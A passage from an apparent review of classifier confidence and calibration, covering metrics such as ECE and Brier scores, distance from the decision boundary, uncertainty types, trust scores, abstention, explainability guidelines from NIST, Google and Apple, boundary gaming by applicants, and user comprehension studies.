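The ECE formula drops the sign of each gap, so a classifier that is 11 points overconfident gets the same value as one that is 11 points underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore splits the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part that add up to the total. ECE also depends on the number of bins and, according to *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), is biased in finite samples. The bias comes from chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier labels ten patients, each with a confidence of 0.8, it has only about a 30% chance of getting exactly eight right, and any other result adds to the error.

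Small models can be overconfident too. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with a large data set and few parameters. Newer methods for tables of data, such as patient records, can be better calibrated. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can classify the rows of a new one. *TabTune* (2025) reports an ECE below 0.05 for TabPFN, while combinations of decision trees often exceeded 0.08. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), which applied the method to numerical summaries of images and other media, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than TabPFN but worse calibrated.

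It has become hard to predict whether an image classifier will be overconfident or underconfident, so a designer can't assume either. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in 2017, and Minderer and colleagues found good calibration in the newest networks of 2021. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, one of their newer networks, and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt was more accurate (86.2% against 81.8%) but underconfident. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, nevertheless describes the miscalibration that remains in neural networks as usually overconfidence.

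Large language models also show large confidence errors, but researchers usually measure their confidence by asking them to write it down, and that number has no direct link to a decision boundary. In one test condition in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its stated confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 had the second-best performance of the models tested. GPT-5.2's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point in its highest confidence group, where a user is most likely to accept an answer without checking.

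ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Their headline finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is weaker. It compares Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, and both have a reported score of 0.103.

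### A threshold away from one half

Suppose the clinic lowers its cut-off for the label "high risk" from a 50% chance of illness to 30%. The new cut-off minimises expected harm if a missed illness is 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm.

In the original two-feature classifier, the boundary moves from a score of 0 to a score of log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. A patient with the values (0.5, 0.25) has a score of exactly 0, and so now lies 0.42 from the boundary on the "high risk" side, twice as far as case B was from the old one. But the predicted probability is still 0.5, so the label is as likely to be wrong as right. An error here would not mean the classifier is faulty, because the patient resembles the training data and the probability may be perfectly calibrated.

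With the new threshold, labels at the same distance from the boundary can also have different chances of being right, depending on the side. A patient 0.42 from the boundary on the "low risk" side has a 16% chance of illness, so that label has an 84% chance of being right. Immediately on either side of the boundary, the "high risk" label is right about 30% of the time and the "low risk" label about 70%.

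### Many small changes at once

A case with hundreds or thousands of features can be far from the boundary by one measure of distance and very close by another. For example, a linear classifier for black-and-white photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1, might have 10,000 weights that are each 0.02 or −0.02. The length of the weight list, ‖w‖, is √(10,000 × 0.0004) = 2, the same as in the two-feature classifier. A photograph with a score of 10 is therefore at a distance of 5 from the boundary and has a predicted probability of 99.995%.

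Darkening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05, and brightening every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, would lower the score by only 0.001 per pixel. Together, these changes would lower it by 10 and bring the photograph to the boundary, and a person might not notice the difference. In the two-feature classifier, changing each feature by 0.05 would lower the score by at most 0.14.

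The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If each pixel became brighter or darker by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.1. Ordinary camera noise is therefore unlikely to flip this label, but someone who knows the weights can easily choose changes that do.

Neural networks are open to the same kind of manipulation, and their confidence does not reveal it. Hein and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of test images, chosen to mislead the network. For colour photographs, they changed each pixel value by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence rose from 0.95 on the original photographs to 1.00 on the altered ones. In random pairs of one original and one altered photograph, the network was more confident about the original only about 3% of the time.

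Distance and probability can therefore also conflict for the original photographs, since a network can classify one with high probability even when a barely visible change would move it across a boundary. If nobody has tampered with the image, the probability is the better guide to whether the classification is correct, because such precisely coordinated changes hardly ever occur by accident. The short distance matters more if somebody may have tampered with the image.

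### Overlapping classes and missing data

Cases B and C are uncertain for different reasons. Patients with B's readings sometimes turn out positive and sometimes negative, and more training data would not change that. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit whose shape lies between a 1 and a 7. C is uncertain because the clinic has never seen a similar patient. This is epistemic uncertainty, and data from a few dozen patients with similar readings would reduce it.

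A single probability doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge. Senge, Bösner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin in *Reliable Classification*. Someone who knows the coin is fair will give heads a probability of one half, and so will someone who knows nothing about the coin and averages over every possible bias. A hundred more throws would teach the second person a lot about the coin's bias, which the first person already knows.

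Distance from the boundary can reflect only aleatoric uncertainty. The distance is calculated as (w·x + b)/‖w‖, where w is the weights, b is the constant and x is the features of the case. Training sets the weights partly according to how much the classes overlap, so a short distance can indicate overlap. But the formula has no term for the number of training patients near the case, so the distance is the same whether there were a thousand or none.

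Senge and colleagues measure the two kinds separately by considering many possible models instead of only the best-fitting one. Each model gets a plausibility between 0 and 1 according to how well it explains the data compared with the best. They then ask how far some plausible model gives each class a high probability:

π(class) = the largest value, over all models, of min(plausibility of the model, 2p − 1)

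Here p is the model's probability for the class, and negative values of 2p − 1 count as zero. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of π(positive) and π(negative), so it is high when some plausible models give the positive class a high probability and others give the negative class a high probability. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of those two values, so it is high when no plausible model gives either class a high probability.

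If only one model is plausible and it gives case A a probability of 0.88, then π(positive) is 0.76 and π(negative) is 0. The epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.24, which is 1 minus A's margin of confidence. If every model is equally plausible, both values of π are 1, and the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

The method was tested on 1,199 patients with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease. Five yes-or-no features gave 32 possible combinations. One classifier recorded how often each combination went with the disease, and its epistemic uncertainty was much higher for rare combinations (a rank correlation of −0.91 with the number of patients who had the combination). For logistic regression, the correlation was only −0.15, because it gives each feature the same effect in every patient, so its estimates for rare combinations depend on data from common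 ones.

This reliance on assumptions matters for case C. If the method allows only straight boundaries, every line that fits the training patients well may put C on the positive side. The plausible models then all give C the same label, so its epistemic uncertainty is low. Senge and colleagues use a drawing of a similar case to show that plausible models classify it differently once curved boundaries are allowed. A measure of missing knowledge can therefore fail to flag C too, if its designer has ruled out the models that would make C uncertain.

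### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the steepness of the curve that converts scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits a new curve. Temperature scaling, a related method for neural networks, divides all class scores by a constant T before softmax. Testers choose T using held-out cases with known answers. For the doubled classifier, the right value is T = 2, which brings case A's probability back from 98% to 88%. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021.

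The recalibration methods worked about as well on images of skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less well on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, temperature scaling brought the expected calibration error of other classifiers down to TabPFN's level. They remained less accurate than TabPFN, since dividing all the scores by the same constant doesn't change which class scores highest.

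With two classes, this kind of recalibration also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, as *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* points out. Case C stays at the top of the list. Lowering C's probability to 60% would require a T of about 53, which would also lower case A's to 51%. Hein and colleagues make the same point about ReLU networks, where confidence still approaches 1 under any fixed T, only farther out.

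Recalibration can make calibration worse when conditions change. For EVA, another of the newer networks in Hekler and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two worst levels of image corruption. This is probably because scaling had removed the network's underconfidence on clean images, which would have offset its lower accuracy on corrupted ones. A clinic that recalibrates on last year's patients should check the calibration again when it buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population.

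### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far a case lies from the training cases. Some classifiers do this by design. In a radial basis function network, each training case contributes to the class scores, and its contribution fades to almost nothing with distance. Far from all the data, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives every class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues also proved this behaviour, and described achieving it in other neural networks as an open problem.

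The trust score, proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, can be added to any finished classifier. It first discards a share of the training cases in each class that lie in sparse areas, since these may be outliers. It then computes a ratio:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A ratio above 1 means that the predicted class is the nearest one. A ratio below 1 means that some other class is nearer, which is a warning that the label may be wrong. Here are the trust scores for the three cases, with invented training patients and no cases discarded:

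| Case | Distance from the boundary | Nearest positive patient | Nearest negative patient | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 away | 1.3 away | 6.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 away | 0.32 away | 1.6 |
| C | 10.7 | 7.1 away | 10.9 away | 1.5 |

C moves from first place to last. But its trust score is almost the same as B's, although B lies close to known patients of both classes and C lies far from all of them. A doctor can't tell from this ratio whether a patient is borderline or of an unknown kind. She could tell from the distance to the nearest known patient, which is 0.2 for B and 7.1 for C. An unfamiliar case can also get a high ratio if the other class is much farther away still.

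The trust score's mathematical guarantee is also limited. Under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means that the label probably agrees with that of the best possible classifier for the available features, but even that classifier is often wrong where the classes overlap.

On five standard data sets with a small to moderate number of features, the trust score identified correct and incorrect labels better than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Image collections showed little or no gain, and the result on one with 100 classes was essentially negative. Distances between images are less informative, and the result depends on which of a network's internal representations is used to compute them.

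*Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum, 2017) computed confidence from distances in the network's second-to-last layer, and reported that this detected errors and new kinds of input better than common confidence scores did. The method relied on training the network so that distances in that layer were meaningful.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) combines distance from the boundary with distance from the training data. For each class, it measures how far an image lies from the convex hull of that class's training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. An image counts as clear if it is inside the hull of its predicted class and far from any boundary. An image outside that hull is ambiguous even if the network is confident. On CIFAR-10, assigning each image to the class with the nearest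 hull was right 94.40% of the time, against 94.37% for the network's own decisions, so position relative to the training data predicted the class about as well as the boundaries did. The paper is a preprint that still contains drafting notes, and the measure needs independent testing.

None of these distances corrects the percentages or accounts for a moved threshold. A trust score of 6.5 doesn't translate naturally into the chance that the decision is right, and, like distance from the boundary, it changes with the units of the features.

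### Abstaining

A classifier can also decline to label cases that look too uncertain and pass them to a person. In the chest-pain study, Senge and colleagues ranked patients by total uncertainty and gradually removed the most uncertain ones. Accuracy on the remaining patients rose for both the classifiers and the family doctors. The researchers inferred the doctors' uncertainty from the doctors' own probability estimates. Before any patients were removed, logistic regression was right for 92.1% of them, only modestly better than the 88.7% that labelling everyone healthy would have achieved. Because the ranking added the two kinds of uncertainty together, the experiment doesn't show that separating them improves abstention.

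How well abstaining works depends on the measure that triggers it. If predicted probability were the trigger, the classifier would abstain on case B and still decide case C. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* show the same weakness. In the second test condition, five answers had a stated confidence between 60 and 89, and four of them were wrong. Withholding those five would have left 118 answers with a confidence of 90 or more, about 22 of them wrong.

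*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) instead sends a case to a human operator when the network's output lies too far from the typical output for the class it predicts. The limit for each class is the smallest distance at which the network wrongly gave a known case that label. The method gave consistent results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. But it measures distance between output probabilities, so an unfamiliar input that gets a probability near 1 can land close to the typical output and not be sent to the operator. Catching case C requires a limit on distance from the training patients.

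The clinic must also decide where to place the zone of abstention. With a cut-off of 0.3, a zone that extends 0.2 on either side of the boundary would refer patients whose chance of illness is between about 22% and 39%. The patient with a probability of 0.5, who lies 0.42 from the boundary, would get the label "high risk" without further review.

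## The design principles that recommend showing confidence

The advice to show users a confidence value comes mostly from a broader literature on making automatic systems understandable. The basic reasoning is that people who can overrule a system need a way to tell when they should. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed four properties specifically for confidence values, but most published principles concern explanations in general and don't mention distance from the boundary. The three earlier cases show how well a distance would satisfy these principles. Case A is a fairly clear positive, B lies close to the boundary, and C lies very far from it but resembles no patient in the training data.

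### Intelligibility

In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards concluded that context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer, would have to leave many decisions to people. For example, an office system might forward a worker's calls to whichever room he is in, but its sensors can't detect whether he wants to be disturbed. Bellotti and Edwards argued that people can decide sensibly only if they know what the system has inferred, on what basis, and what it is about to do. They called this requirement intelligibility.

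One of their examples is a thermostat that displays its target temperature. If a room is hot but the displayed setting is reasonable, a person can work out that the air conditioning is faulty, which she couldn't tell from the heat alone.

Showing a classifier's confidence extends this reasoning to classifiers. A doctor who sees only "high risk" can't tell whether the decision was close. Bellotti and Edwards wanted designers to allow for errors in a system's inferences, though they did not ask for a number.

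Lim and Dey made the idea more specific by sorting explanations according to the questions users may ask: why an application did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do in another situation, and how certain it is. In *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications* (2011), they then tested whether explanations could backfire when an application's certainty was very low. In a large controlled study of one application that sensed location and another that sensed sound, explanations helped when certainty was high. In general, their effect on users' impressions depended on the application's certainty and on whether it had behaved appropriately.

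If users think less of an application that admits it is unsure, its maker has a reason to hide low confidence, even though users most need a warning when confidence is low. But better confidence information doesn't always change users' impressions, as Nizri and colleagues found when they calibrated a model's predictions.

### Sound, complete and not overwhelming

Kulesza and colleagues developed their principles in 2015 for explanatory debugging, in which a system explains its predictions so that users can correct it. For example, a user might tell an email sorter to give less weight to a misleading word. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) lists soundness, completeness and not overwhelming the user among the resulting criteria. An explanation is sound if it is true of the system, and complete if it leaves out nothing important about how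 the system reached its output.

The principle that explanations should be complete supports showing confidence, because an explanation that lists only the features behind a label makes a borderline case look as clear as one far from the decision boundary.

An exact distance from the boundary is sound, and a single number is unlikely to overwhelm anyone.

A single number is far from complete. It would help to add the units, the threshold, a comparison with other patients and the distance to the nearest training patient, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient might not read it all.

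The designer therefore has to decide what to leave out in each case. The important fact about B is that a small change would alter the label, while for C it is that the training data contained no similar patients. If there is room for only one line about C, "unlike any patient in the training data" is much more useful than "10.7 from the boundary", though both are true.

### The limits of a system's competence

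Mueller and colleagues drew on four decades of research to propose their own list of design principles. None of the principles recommends showing a confidence value. The closest idea in their review is that people understand a system better when they know its "boundary conditions", meaning the limits within which it performs well.

Unlike the decision boundary, these limits separate cases the classifier handles well from cases it handles badly, whichever label it gives them. C is deep inside the positive region but well outside the range of competence, so a user who confuses the two boundaries will trust the label for C most.

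Mueller and colleagues recommend teaching users where a system's competence ends through contrasts, such as examples of its successes beside examples of its failures, and by letting users experiment with it. They also describe a scorecard with eight levels of support for users trying to explain a system to themselves. The lowest level is no explanation. Higher levels include highlighted features, examples of failures and, at the top, diagnoses of why failures happened.

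A bare distance doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight levels. A display that shows what would have to change for the classifier to decide differently belongs at the seventh level, which covers comparisons. But Mueller and colleagues caution that a higher level is not necessarily more effective in a given case.

Another of their principles is that a system need not explain everything, because people usually want an explanation when something surprises them. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alam in which explanations affected users' trust in a simulated diagnosis system only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. If the same is true of confidence values, a display could stay blank for case A and show a warning for B. But if a short distance from the boundary triggered the warning, the display would stay blank for C too.

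Mueller and colleagues also warn that people may trust a system more simply because they have more information about it, whether or not they understand it better. This could happen with a confidence display, even one designed to discourage over-reliance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made the limits of competence a separate principle. In its report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should:

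1. provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
2. provide explanations that its intended users can understand (meaningful);
3. provide explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy);
4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output (knowledge limits).

Phillips and colleagues explain the fourth principle with a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program should reply that the image quality is too low to identify the species.

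Case B is like the blurry bird, and case C is like the apple, so withholding only the labels near the boundary would satisfy just part of the principle.

A classifier could satisfy this principle without displaying a number, by referring both B and C to a doctor with a one-line reason for each. Displaying a percentage beside every label, including C's, would not satisfy it.

The third principle protects users less than its name might suggest, because an explanation can correctly describe how a system reached a wrong answer. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. The distance of 10.7 for C is accurate as an explanation, whatever C's true label is.

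Accuracy can also conflict with the second principle, that users should understand the explanation. A detailed explanation may describe the system accurately but be useless to most of its audience. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out the reasons for the warning so that a wide audience can understand it and act quickly. By the same logic, "Uncertain: get a second opinion" may be more useful in a busy emergency ward than a distance or a percentage.

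### Google's and Apple's advice on displays

Technology companies have published more practical advice. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the People + AI Guidebook first released in 2019, advises designers to decide whether to show confidence at all before they choose a format. They might leave it out if it wouldn't affect what users do, since few people would act differently on 85.8% than on 87%. They should also reconsider showing it if less experienced users could misread it, because a misleadingly high value may lead people to accept a result blindly.

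Apple's advice, also from 2019, tells designers to find out what their confidence values mean before presenting them, and then generally to translate them into concepts people already understand. Zhao and Xu (2025) reproduce this advice in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, which collects standards and company guidelines.

| Display | Google PAIR | Apple, in Zhao and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Risky, because it assumes users understand probability | Suitable where people expect statistics or numbers |
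| Word categories | Choose the cut-offs carefully and state what to do in each category | Consider these if confidence has to be shown directly |
| Several possible answers | Especially useful when confidence is low | List the most likely answer first |
| Chart | Some common types work best for experts in particular fields | No specific advice |
| No display | An option if confidence would not affect decisions or could mislead | Generally avoid showing the result itself when confidence is low |

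A raw distance meets these standards poorly because, unlike a percentage, it has no familiar scale. Even with percentages, Google PAIR worries that new users won't know whether 80% is high or low in a given context.

Designers could follow Apple's advice by translating the distance into a change in the features, such as the extra income the bank customer would have needed. This would also give the customer something to do, in line with Apple's recommendation to express confidence as an actionable suggestion wherever possible.

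Apple suggests implying confidence through the order of results, which would spare users the raw number, but sorting patients by distance would put C at the top. However, Apple advises designers to rank results only if they know how confidence relates to quality. A designer who had checked this for unfamiliar patients would not sort them by distance.

Some of the advice suits consumer products better than medical decisions. Leaving out uncertain results works for a music app recommending songs, but not for a clinic assessing patients. Offering several possible answers works for a skin image that might show a mole or a melanoma. But with only two classes, the list would always contain both "high risk" and "low risk", so the user would learn nothing from it.

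Google PAIR also recommends telling users which relevant data the system lacks. In its example, a running app warns that it is after 6 p.m. and that its suggested routes don't take street lighting into account. A distance or probability calculated from the app's data couldn't convey this. A doctor may know that Boris has just stopped taking a drug that the classifier has no record of, but she can allow for this only if she knows which features the classifier uses.

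Completeness and simplicity conflict here as well. Google PAIR generally prefers partial explanations, which leave out whatever is unknown, too complex or not useful. A designer can show a short message first and offer the details on request. This works for users who know they need the details, but a doctor who sees "very confident" beside C has no obvious reason to ask for more.

### Experiments and expert judgement

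Much of this guidance is expert judgement. Bellotti and Edwards wrote an essay and argued from examples. The criteria of soundness and completeness can be applied to an explanation without consulting users, and Mueller and colleagues note that another research team called this approach "unvalidated guidelines".

Mueller and colleagues base their principles more directly on experiments, including tests of tutorials, examples and explanations in medical diagnosis. They still expect methods that worked in one setting to fail in others, and want designers to test any explanation with its intended users doing their actual work. The studies they review cover many kinds of explanation, so the support for displaying a confidence value is only indirect.

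NIST developed its principles through a public workshop and a public comment period. This gave a range of people a chance to object, but it didn't test whether users make better decisions when a system follows the principles. Phillips and colleagues present the principles as a starting point for future measurement, and say methods for measuring whether an explanation is accurate or meaningful are still being developed.

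The evidence behind Google's guidebook is harder to judge. The guidebook cites academic research and draws on dozens of the company's own user studies, whose details are proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the warning about percentages comes from an experiment or a designer's experience, or what participants in any such experiment saw. Zhao and Xu list Apple's recommendations on confidence without any supporting experiments. These recommendations were already six years old when their collection appeared in 2025.

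The documents also draw on one another, so their agreement that users should know a system's limits is weaker evidence than it looks and does not amount to several independent tests of a display. Mueller and colleagues cite Kulesza as well as Lim and Dey. NIST cites Mueller and colleagues, and Google PAIR cites Lee and See's review of trust in automation.

Google PAIR tells designers to test confidence displays with users, but its sample questions are a poor way to detect misunderstanding. These cover how much users trust a recommendation, what questions they have about it, what would increase their trust, and how satisfied they are with the explanation. A doctor who believed that a distance of 10.7 guaranteed a correct label could report high trust and complete satisfaction, and only a comprehension test would reveal the mistake.

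### Gaming the boundary

All these principles favour giving users at least some information about how a decision was made. One argument against doing so for decisions near the boundary is that people who learn where it lies may be able to cheat.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, model an organisation, such as a bank, that explains its classifier by publishing anonymous profiles of past applicants with its decisions. New applicants can misreport their own details, but only up to a certain amount. They know what kind of classifier the bank uses, so they can consider every classifier of that kind that agrees with the published decisions. An applicant with the true profile x then works out how much a false profile x′ would improve her chances:

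π(x, x′) = share of these classifiers that accept x′ − share that accept x

She misreports only if π is high enough to outweigh the cost and risk.

Suppose the bank accepts everyone above a secret cut-off on a 100-point scale, and the closest published profiles are a refusal at 48 and an acceptance at 52. If an applicant at 49 thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between those two scores, claiming to be at 51 raises her chance of acceptance by 2/4, or 50 percentage points. If the closest published profiles were at 40 and 60, the same lie would raise her chance by only 2/20, or 10 percentage points.

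Yan and Zhang call the second strategy margin-distancing. The bank withholds profiles close to the boundary and publishes the rest. Only applicants near the boundary can change the decision with a small lie, so the bank needs to keep only that region uncertain.

For straight boundaries through the origin, and under idealised assumptions about the data and applicants' beliefs, they proved that withholding more profiles never makes the most promising lie more attractive. Without these assumptions, withholding more profiles can sometimes make that lie more attractive. In simulations with two sets of credit data, withholding profiles generally reduced the gain from lying, and with a linear classifier a small amount of withholding achieved much of the reduction. No real applicants took part, so the simulations didn't measure how many people would try to cheat or how well they would do it.

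The study did not test confidence displays, but exact distances could reveal even more than published profiles. Suppose A, B and C are loan applicants who know that the bank uses a straight boundary, and they compare their feature values and distances. They can write down three equations, in which u₁, u₂ and c describe the boundary:

1.5u₁ + 0.75u₂ + c = 1.0

0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ + c = 0.2

8u₁ + 8u₂ + c = 10.7

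The solution is u₁ = 0.6, u₂ = 0.8 and c = −0.5, so the boundary is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0.5, the same line as in the original classifier. With 100 features, the same method would need 101 suitable applicants. Exact percentages from logistic regression would also reveal the boundary, because applicants could convert them back into scores. Rounded percentages would reveal it less precisely, and word categories less precisely still.

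Showing users what would change the decision is the riskiest display by this standard. Yan and Zhang rule it out whenever the aim is to prevent gaming, because the altered profile is at the boundary and shows the applicant exactly which false claims would succeed. Phillips and colleagues note that such explanations can protect intellectual property because they need not reveal a system's inner workings. Both points can be true, since a bank could conceal its formula from an applicant and still show her a false profile that would get her a loan.

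Whether gaming is a concern depends on who sees the display. A doctor deciding how to treat Anna gains nothing by falsifying her blood pressure, so the risk of gaming is no reason for the clinic to hide the distance from the doctor. A loan applicant has an obvious motive to falsify her profile, but she might also change it honestly. If she learns that she has too much debt, she might pay some of it off, which could make her a better borrower. Yan and Zhang would count this as gaming too, because they treat all changes to a profile that way.

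The main reply to the gaming argument is that people need information about a decision to contest it, and those near the boundary often need it most. Suppose the bank's cut-off is 50 and it refuses an applicant at 49 because a clerk entered her salary slightly wrong. If she learns that a small correction would change the decision, she has a good reason to check her file and appeal. The same correction would not help an applicant at 10. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that withholding explanations may disproportionately affect people near the boundary, and they found that it affected different groups unequally.

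Zhao and Xu likewise want users to be able to audit and challenge a system's decisions. Google PAIR goes further for software that governments use in criminal sentencing, and considers complete disclosure necessary for decisions to be fair and contestable. Both arguments are about fairness, and neither document includes a test of whether showing confidence helps people appeal successfully.

A bank can also reduce gaming without hiding the boundary. In Yan and Zhang's model, applicants have more reason to lie when they can get away with larger lies. Checking reported salaries against payslips would limit those lies, and the applicant at 49 could still find out how close she came to the boundary.

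## Comprehension tests: what people read from boundary and confidence displays

Two experiments come close to testing whether lay people understand boundary and confidence displays, but neither showed participants both. One showed them a map of the boundary, and the other showed them confidence values.

### A map with two measurements

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues; preprint 2023, journal version 2025) tested 200 people in the UK. Participants read about a classifier that used seven health measurements, including blood glucose and body mass index, to label a person "high risk" or "low risk" for a chronic disease. The classifier was a logistic regression for 101 participants and a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no questions, for the other 99. Most participants (79%) reported little or no knowledge of machine learning.

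Everyone saw four explanations in random order, each for a different disease and a different person:

- a map of the boundary, with two measurements on the axes and a note that the other measurements stay fixed;
- a bar chart of feature importance, which shows how heavily the classifier relies on each measurement overall;
- a counterfactual sentence, such as one telling a high-risk person that a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have meant "low risk";
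- the model itself, as an equation with its weights or a diagram of the tree.

Participants judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One of the statements could be judged from the explanation. For the map, it might be that raising this person's glucose to 150 and BMI to 40 would change the label from low to high risk. To judge it, a participant had to find the new position on the map and see which side of the boundary it was on.

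The other statement could not be judged from the display, so "cannot infer" was correct. For the map, the statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven measurements for this person's result. The map can't show this because it leaves out the other five. The researchers had picked BMI and glucose at random from the measurements the classifier used.

| Explanation | Correct on the answerable statement | Correct on the unanswerable statement |
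|---|---|---|
| Map of the boundary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the coefficients of the study's statistical model, since the paper shows these rates only in a chart.

The map was by far the easiest to read correctly, but about three-quarters of participants also drew a conclusion from it that it didn't support. Xuan and colleagues call this over-interpretation, and they count answers of "false" as well as "true" because the map doesn't support either answer.

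They conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more likely it is to mislead. Their results support a narrower claim. Scores on the answerable statements were much higher with the map (85%) than with the model itself (50%), but on the unanswerable ones the difference was small and not statistically significant. Only the counterfactual sentence did significantly better than the rest. Its comparison with the map is also the fairest, because the unanswerable statement was the same for both. Fewer people assumed that BMI and glucose were the most influential measurements when they read about them in a sentence than when they saw them on the axes of a map.

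Some of the over-interpretation may come from people expecting a quiz question to have an answer. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of their eight statements, when it was correct for four. Someone who chose it that often without looking at the explanations would get about 23% of the unanswerable statements right, close to the map's result. But participants did distinguish somewhat between answerable and unanswerable statements, since at most 15% can have chosen "cannot infer" for the map's answerable statement.

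### Confidence in a wrong reading

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Across all four explanations, their average confidence was only slightly lower for unanswerable statements (67), which they mostly got wrong, than for answerable ones (72).

People who were right about the map's answerable statement were significantly more confident than those who were wrong. Confidence did not differ significantly between people who were right and wrong about the unanswerable statement, so users who read too much into a map can't rely on their own doubts to warn them. For feature importance and the model itself, people who over-interpreted were significantly more confident than those who recognised the limits.

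Participants also rated the map the easiest of the four to understand, almost half a point ahead of feature importance and more than two points ahead of the model itself on a seven-point scale. A designer who relied on such ratings would choose the map without learning about the over-interpretation.

Participants who did well on the answerable statements were not significantly better at the unanswerable ones, so understanding what the explanations showed did not keep people from reading too much into them. Participants with more education did better on both. Those who scored higher on a graph-reading test did slightly worse on the answerable statements. This is hard to explain and is a reason for caution about the study's findings on individual differences.

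Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations so that each shows what the other leaves out. For example, a feature importance chart beside the map would show whether BMI and glucose were the most influential measurements. They doubt that a list of limitations would be enough, because any explanation leaves out too much to list. They did not test either remedy.

### No statement about distance

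None of the statements in the study's appendix is about distance from the boundary or the classifier's certainty, so the study does not directly test whether people can read confidence from a map.

The answerable statements come closest to testing whether people can interpret distance from the boundary. To judge whether a glucose of 135 would change the label, a participant has to see whether that change crosses the boundary. This is the "hard to flip" meaning of distance, and the 85% result suggests that most lay people can read it from a map with two features.

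The study didn't test whether participants would also assume that a label far from the boundary is more likely to be right. It could have included the statement: "The classifier is more likely to be right about this person than about someone closer to the line." The correct answer would be "cannot infer", because the map doesn't show how often the classifier is right at each distance. If participants treated this statement like the one about influence, most would get it wrong, but that is a guess based on one statement about a different subject.

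The researchers also used only people whom the classifier had labelled correctly. This made sense for a study of explanations, but it meant that no participant saw a map with a wrongly labelled person far from the boundary.

### Picking the prediction the model is surest of

Le and colleagues did test confidence values in their 2023 study, the source of the two counterfactual displays described earlier. They recruited 180 experienced crowd workers in the United States, 90 for each of two data sets. A logistic regression predicted whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 in the income data, and whether someone would leave their company in the employee data. Each confidence value was the gap between the two class probabilities, called the margin of confidence.

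Each participant answered ten questions. Every question described three people, gave the classifier's label for each, and asked which label the classifier was most confident about. In one question, three married 25-year-olds differed only in occupation, which was service, manager or skilled specialty. The classifier predicted that all three earned less than $50,000.

A control group of 30 saw only this information. Another 30 also saw a table of examples, and the last 30 saw a graph of confidence against the feature in question. In the earlier income example, the table lists the confidence for a 63-year-old as 57.8% in a service job, 42.1% in a skilled specialty and 30.1% as a manager. Anyone who read these values could tell that "service" was the answer for the 25-year-olds too.

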